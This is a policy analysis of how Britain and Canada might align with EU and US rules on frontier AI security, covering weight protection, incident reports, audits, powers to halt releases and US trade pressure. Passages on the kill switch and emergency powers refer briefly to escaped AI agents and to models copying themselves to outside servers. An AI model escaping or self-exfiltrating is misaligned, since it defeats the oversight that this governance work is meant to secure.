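A hypothetical example illustrates the security argument for matching. Suppose a developer keeps the same weights at three data centres in three countries. Each year a thief has a 1% chance of success at each of two sites and a 10% chance at the third, and the risks are independent. The chance that the weights stay safe at all three sites for a year is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.90, or 88.2%, so the chance of theft from at least one site is 11.8%.

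| Change | Yearly chance of a theft from at least one site |
|---|---|
| No change | 11.8% |
| The two strong sites cut their risk to 0.1% | 10.2% |
| The weak site cuts its risk to 1% | 3.0% |
| The strong sites relax to the weak site's 10% | 27.1% |

Making the two strong sites ten times safer barely reduces the total risk, because a thief can still target the weak one. Bringing the weak site up to the others' level removes about three-quarters of the total risk. But if the three countries agreed on the weakest country's standard, the risk would more than double, so whether matching helps depends on which standard they choose.

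An intelligence service would look for the easiest site rather than choose one at random, which makes the weak site matter even more. The independence assumption can also fail in a way that makes the weak site matter less. An employee who can log in to all three sites could copy the weights from any of them, and better locks at the weak site would not stop that.

The example applies only where copies are spread across countries. If all the copies are in Texas, a Canadian rule about data centres in Canada does not protect them.

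### The case for differing

Some differences reflect local law. The EU's Code asks developers to report breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Britain could not copy that line word for word, because that law no longer applies there. Differences can also reflect local threats. If British intelligence learned that a foreign service was recruiting staff at AI companies in London, the government might want stricter vetting there than the Code requires.

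Different rules can also serve as an experiment. CSIS describes the American states as test beds whose results Congress could use. From 2028, Illinois will require independent audits and California will not, so legislators could compare the two states.

By comparing the two states, legislators could learn how much the audits cost, whether companies can find qualified auditors, and what the auditors discover. They will learn less about whether audits prevent theft. The same few developers operate in both states, and a company that improves its defences for an Illinois auditor improves them for California as well, so no group of developers would be left under only the weaker rule to compare with. Thefts of frontier weights are also too rare for a meaningful comparison.

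A partner's standard may also be too low. New York gave up its broader duty to report thefts when it adopted California's definitions.

A partner may also reverse its policy, as the United States did on Biden's reporting rules. The EU has also postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027 at the earliest. Critics called the delay a retreat, according to eTrade for all, a UN-led trade partnership. The delay did not affect the security duties for systemic-risk models, but a country that had tied its own law to the EU's high-risk rules would have had to decide quickly whether to delay its own rules too.

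A country can reduce the risk of losing a rule it shares with a partner by adopting a dated version of it, which stays in force even if the partner repeals the original. The country must then update its copy when the partner improves the original.

### The value of a second check

Accepting a partner's review saves a developer from going through another one, but it also removes a chance to catch what the partner missed. Suppose an American review has a 30% chance of missing a security flaw. If Britain accepts that review, the chance stays at 30%. If Britain also does its own equally good, independent review, the chance that both miss the flaw falls to 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%.

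Shared methods reduce this gain. Suppose both countries use a checklist that overlooks the part of the system where 20% of flaws occur, and each reviewer independently misses one in eight of the remaining flaws. Each reviewer still misses 30% of flaws, as before, but about 21% now get past both. If the reviewers had identical blind spots, both would miss the same 30%, and the second review would add nothing.

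Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked differently on the British and American cyber tasks in its joint test, which gives some reason to expect different reviewers to find different things. But that test measured capabilities, and nobody has published a comparison of two countries' reviews of how well the same developer protects its model weights.

A second review takes up the developer's time and makes a mistaken objection more likely. If two reviewers each wrongly object to 5% of sound systems, and their errors are independent, almost 10% of sound systems will face at least one mistaken objection. A second reviewer who needs deep access also gives thieves another target. The example therefore supports common requirements checked in different ways, with the second reviewer looking hardest at whatever the first method covers badly.

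### Whether EU rules spread abroad

Companies and governments outside Europe have often ended up following EU rules, which is known as the Brussels effect. If this happened with AI security, Britain and Canada could benefit from the EU's rule without passing their own. CeSIA distinguishes two forms of the effect. Companies may apply EU rules worldwide because running two systems costs more than running one, or other governments may write similar laws.

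*Brussels effect or experimentalism* describes two conditions for EU rules to spread through companies. The companies must find it hard to take their business elsewhere, and hard to separate what they supply to the EU from what they supply to other markets. Weight security fits the second condition unusually well, because a developer that serves French and Canadian customers from one copy of a model has to protect that copy to the same standard for both. Incident reports are easier to separate, because a company can report an incident to EU authorities without reporting it to Canadian ones.

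Company behavior since 2025 gives the claim some support. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum except Meta has signed the whole Code. The Thomson Reuters Foundation looked at 2,973 companies worldwide and found that 47% of those citing the AI Act in their governance disclosures are based outside the EU (Hajdari, 2026, *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*).

That percentage makes the effect sound larger than it is. Only 13% of the companies had a formal AI governance framework, and 53% of those cited the Act. The non-European companies therefore number fewer than 100, or about 3% of the sample. The study also covered AI governance in general, so a company could cite the Act because of its hiring software without having a model that needs protection from theft. The foundation called the effect visible but "not yet broad-based".

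CSIS doubts that similar rules elsewhere are the result of EU influence. It points out that President Biden's 2023 executive order preceded the final AI Act and influenced the computing thresholds in both the US and the EU. Some of the same people also worked on several of the texts. Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported an early California bill and then chaired a working group on the EU's Code. On this account, the rules developed together, and one would expect OpenAI to have a single document for California and Brussels whichever had moved first.

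Governments have copied the EU less than companies have. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the Washington research institute CEPA, found that only Canada and Brazil were drafting laws similar to the EU's AI Act. Canada's bill has since lapsed, while Norway is adopting the Act itself. CEPA attributes the lack of imitators to the Act's complexity and the cost of complying before launch. South Korea's and Japan's laws avoided the Act's stricter duties, though *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation* cautions that it is too early to say definitively whether other countries will follow the Act. CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Losing Steam* reports that Britain, Japan and South Korea have narrowed the competition rules for technology companies that they had modelled on the EU's.

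CEPA expected that a scandal could send governments back to the European model. Australia's change of policy after the Medicare breach partly fits this forecast, but the duties Australia plans to impose, such as publishing safety frameworks, resemble California's as much as the EU's.

The clearest case of copying rules so far is among American states. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as apparently coordinated, and predicts that many developers will follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are. A country such as Canada would then get better-protected model weights without passing its own law, but it would have no right to be told if weights were stolen.

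### What regulatory differences cost

Trade economists have tried to measure the cost of differing rules. In a 2009 study for the European Commission, the consultancy Ecorys estimated that if the EU and the United States removed the non-tariff barriers they could realistically change, about half of the total, output would eventually be about 0.7% higher in the EU and 0.3% higher in the United States. The Dutch economists Henk Kox and Arjan Lejour estimated in 2005 that making national rules more alike could raise trade in commercial services within the EU by 30% to 60%. Financial companies surveyed in 2018 by the International Federation of Accountants and Business at OECD, a business lobby, put the cost of diverging national rules at 5% to 10% of their annual turnover.

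There seems to be no comparable estimate for frontier AI security, and these figures are a poor substitute. Ecorys covered barriers across whole economies, including those for car parts and cosmetics. The financial companies were reporting their own costs and had an interest in lighter regulation. A frontier developer sells over the internet, and much of its security spending protects all its customers, so a second country with the same requirements adds little to its costs.

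The burden on developers also depends on which rules differ. Filling in two reporting forms takes some staff time, but two incompatible requirements for secure chips could force a developer to build separate data centres or keep its best models out of one country. Giambertoni concludes that most of companies' compliance burden in Europe comes from the combined effect of data protection law, sectoral rules and national policies, though companies often blame the AI Act.

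### How often developers withhold models

A medium-sized country has to consider that a developer may not sell there. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in Britain.

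The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, above all data protection law. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in Britain. The EU once waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it was the top-ranked model, though European developers could use it through Anthropic's API from the start. Britain never waited for the top-ranked model.

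The 7% figure is a weak reason to oppose a security rule. Smith uses it to argue against Britain's planned powers over AI developers, citing it as evidence that regulation already delays British access. But GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delay, and no delays of publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. It suggested that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

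The study has not been through formal peer review, its claims about companies' motives are inferences from public sources, and its data end before the Commission could fine anyone under the AI Act. A developer facing a fine of 3% of its turnover for weak security might behave differently.

### Trade pressure from Washington

The US government can also use trade measures to punish a partner for its rules. In February 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose taxes or regulations "discriminate" against American companies. Four cases since then show how he has used such threats.

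- **Canada, June 2025.** Trump broke off trade talks over Canada's digital services tax, and Canada dropped the tax two days later.
- **Britain, December 2025.** The United States suspended the Tech Prosperity Deal that the two countries had signed three months earlier. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, demanded "substantial progress" in trade talks first, according to TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal*.
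- **Any country with a digital tax, June 2026.** Trump threatened a 100% tariff on all goods from countries that tax American digital services, as Associated Press' *Trump threatens 100% tax on European imports* (2026) reported.
- **The European Union, July 2026.** After the EU fined Google €890 million under its competition rules, Trump announced an investigation that could lead to tariffs, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*.

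The British case shows how these disputes can affect AI security even though none of them was about protecting AI models. The suspended deal covered joint work on AI standards, quantum computing and nuclear energy, and it stalled over farm products, online safety rules and the British digital tax, according to Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*. Talks restarted in February 2026 but remained stuck on the tax and online safety. Britain could therefore match American AI standards exactly and still lose cooperation because of a dispute over farm products or tax.

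Trump has carried out some of his tariff threats and retreated from others, according to Mason in *Trump threatens fresh EU tariffs after $1 billion Google antitrust fine*. The threats can still influence a government. Days before Andy Burnham became prime minister, British diplomats tried to reassure Trump officials that Burnham would not target American technology companies, according to PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026).

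Moving closer to the EU also risks American objections. In March 2026 the US ambassador to Britain, Warren Stephens, said that Britain's plan to adopt 76 European laws or rules would be "a problem" if it affected American trade, as City AM's *US ambassador* reported. The rules mainly covered farming and food. If the European Commission fines OpenAI or Anthropic over their escaped agents, Washington's response will be the first good evidence of whether it treats AI security the same way.

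### The choice for Britain or Canada

Britain and Canada face similar choices under different constraints. Britain has AISI, Google DeepMind's headquarters and a government that wants closer ties with both the EU and the United States. Canada has a smaller testing institute and depends far more on American trade, but its main model developer, Cohere, has already signed the EU's Code. The table compares the rules the two countries could follow and lists a suggested choice for each requirement.

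| Requirement | EU rule | American rule | Suggested choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight protection | The Code's list, at about SL3 | The developer's own published practices, in California and New York | Match the EU's measures |
| Incident reports | 2 to 15 days, to the AI Office | 72 hours or 15 days, to state agencies | Match the EU's categories, but require a direct report |
| Audits | Security review only if in-house expertise is inadequate | Independent audits in Illinois from 2028 | Accept a partner's audit, and check part of it again |
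| Power to halt release | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Export controls, by letter | Keep a national power, with agreed triggers |

### Weight protection

The case for matching is strongest here, because of the weakest-site problem and because most leading developers have already accepted the measures in the EU's Code. Matching California's rules instead would give Britain or Canada no minimum standard. A British law based on the Code would change little for companies that have signed it, and would matter most for Meta and others that refused.

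Meta would object, as it did in Europe. OpenAI signed the Code, but *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (OpenAI, 2026) favours a federal framework for the United States that builds on state laws and makes CAISI the lead agency. If Congress passed such a law with a real minimum standard, another country could accept compliance with it as equivalent to compliance with its own rules.

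A government worried about American trade pressure could roughly match the EU's level of protection without describing its rule as European. Canada, for example, could require the SL3 controls set out by RAND, an American think tank.

An independent British standard would make more sense above SL3, where the Code leaves developers to decide how strong a state attack to plan for. British intelligence agencies could set that level for weights stored in Britain. They would have little reason to write another version of the basic controls.

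Researchers at the University of Surrey argue that a country with limited resources gets more protection from improving the basic security of its critical infrastructure than from training its own advanced model. Their argument is about public money, so it doesn't count against a rule that developers pay to follow. It is still relevant, because stolen models do the most harm where hospitals and power companies have left old flaws unfixed.

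### Incident reports

A country should require reports to contain the same information its partner requires, but it should not rely on the partner to forward them, since neither the EU nor California has to do so.

Britain could adopt the EU's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches and accept the same form, sent to a British address, at little extra cost to developers. The American definitions are a worse model because they leave out thefts that have not yet hurt anyone. Unlike the AI Act, a British law should state explicitly that the theft of weights is reportable.

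Smith objects that Britain's planned clause on AI incidents would give ministers broad powers with little parliamentary scrutiny. A duty to send a fixed list of facts by a fixed deadline would partly meet that objection, because it would leave ministers less discretion than an open-ended power to ask questions.

### Audits

Governments and developers disagree most about audits. According to CSIS, California's legislature added a requirement to use outside evaluators to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it. New York dropped a similar requirement after fierce opposition. In the EU, industry complained that the Code's rules on outside evaluation went beyond the AI Act. Bengio insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework".

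The GW Regulatory Studies Center argues that American proposals may be stricter than the EU's rules, because the draft Great American AI Act would have required an independent assessment where the EU often accepts a company's own declaration. That comparison fits the EU's rules for high-risk systems better than its rules for frontier models, which rest on the Code. It is still a useful reason not to assume that the EU's rule is always stricter.

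Neither Britain nor Canada has enough specialists to repeat a full audit of every developer. Each could accept an Illinois audit for routine matters, such as login controls, if the auditors had examined the systems that hold the model weights. Each country's own experts could then use different methods on a few questions, such as whether an employee could copy a model unnoticed. This is better than repeating the Illinois checklist, because experts who did that would probably miss the same things as the first auditors.

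The developer would have to agree to this, or a law would have to require it, and American secrecy rules could still limit what foreign experts see.

### Power to halt release

The decision to halt a model is the hardest one for a country to leave to a partner. The partner may halt a model that its allies need, as the US government did in June 2026, or fail to act. If an escaped agent were attacking British hospitals from a British data centre, the British government would not want to wait for the EU to act.

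One of the emergency powers that British MPs have proposed would require data-centre operators to install emergency shutdown equipment and rehearse using it, but would let them challenge an order in the High Court, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*. Andrea Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, said that Britain "is not truly sovereign on AI" if it cannot carry out such a shutdown on its own soil.

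The British government has rejected the idea of an AI kill switch. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* argues that a shutdown would work only if countries agreed on when and how to use it. Such agreement matters less for an attack launched from a British data centre. ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* reports that Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, supports the power but sees reliance on foreign technology as the other half of the problem. His company would benefit if British customers bought fewer American services.

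American states have moved away from requiring developers to be able to shut their models down. California's governor vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have required this, and CSIS found no such duty in the newer frontier bills of California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. Britain and Canada therefore have no state law to copy on this point. They could agree with partners on what would trigger a halt, such as a model copying itself to outside servers, and let each government make the final decision within its own territory.

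### A joint rule among medium-sized countries

Britain and Canada could also write a common rule with other countries in their position. In April 2026 Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said the country would work with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada on AI security, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She added that this should not be seen as weakening the relationship with the United States. It would still be a change of direction for Britain, which the United States Studies Centre in Sydney judged had broadly sided with American instincts on AI regulation under the previous prime minister and aligned less with the EU as a result.

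A common rule would give these countries a larger market to bargain with and let them share scarce inspectors. It would not give them access to data centres in Texas, and France and Germany could not offer terms that conflicted with the AI Act. The practical option is therefore to agree to ask for the EU's measures on model weights and to warn each other of incidents.

Burnham told business leaders in September that he sought a "single set of global principles and standards", but Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", Business Standard reported. A senior figure familiar with the British government's discussions has since described the plan as almost a "coalition of the willing", according to *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, enikos.gr's Greek account of Politico's reporting. Burnham hopes to conclude the pact at the G20 leaders' summit in Manchester in November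 2027, where he would need both the United States and China to agree.
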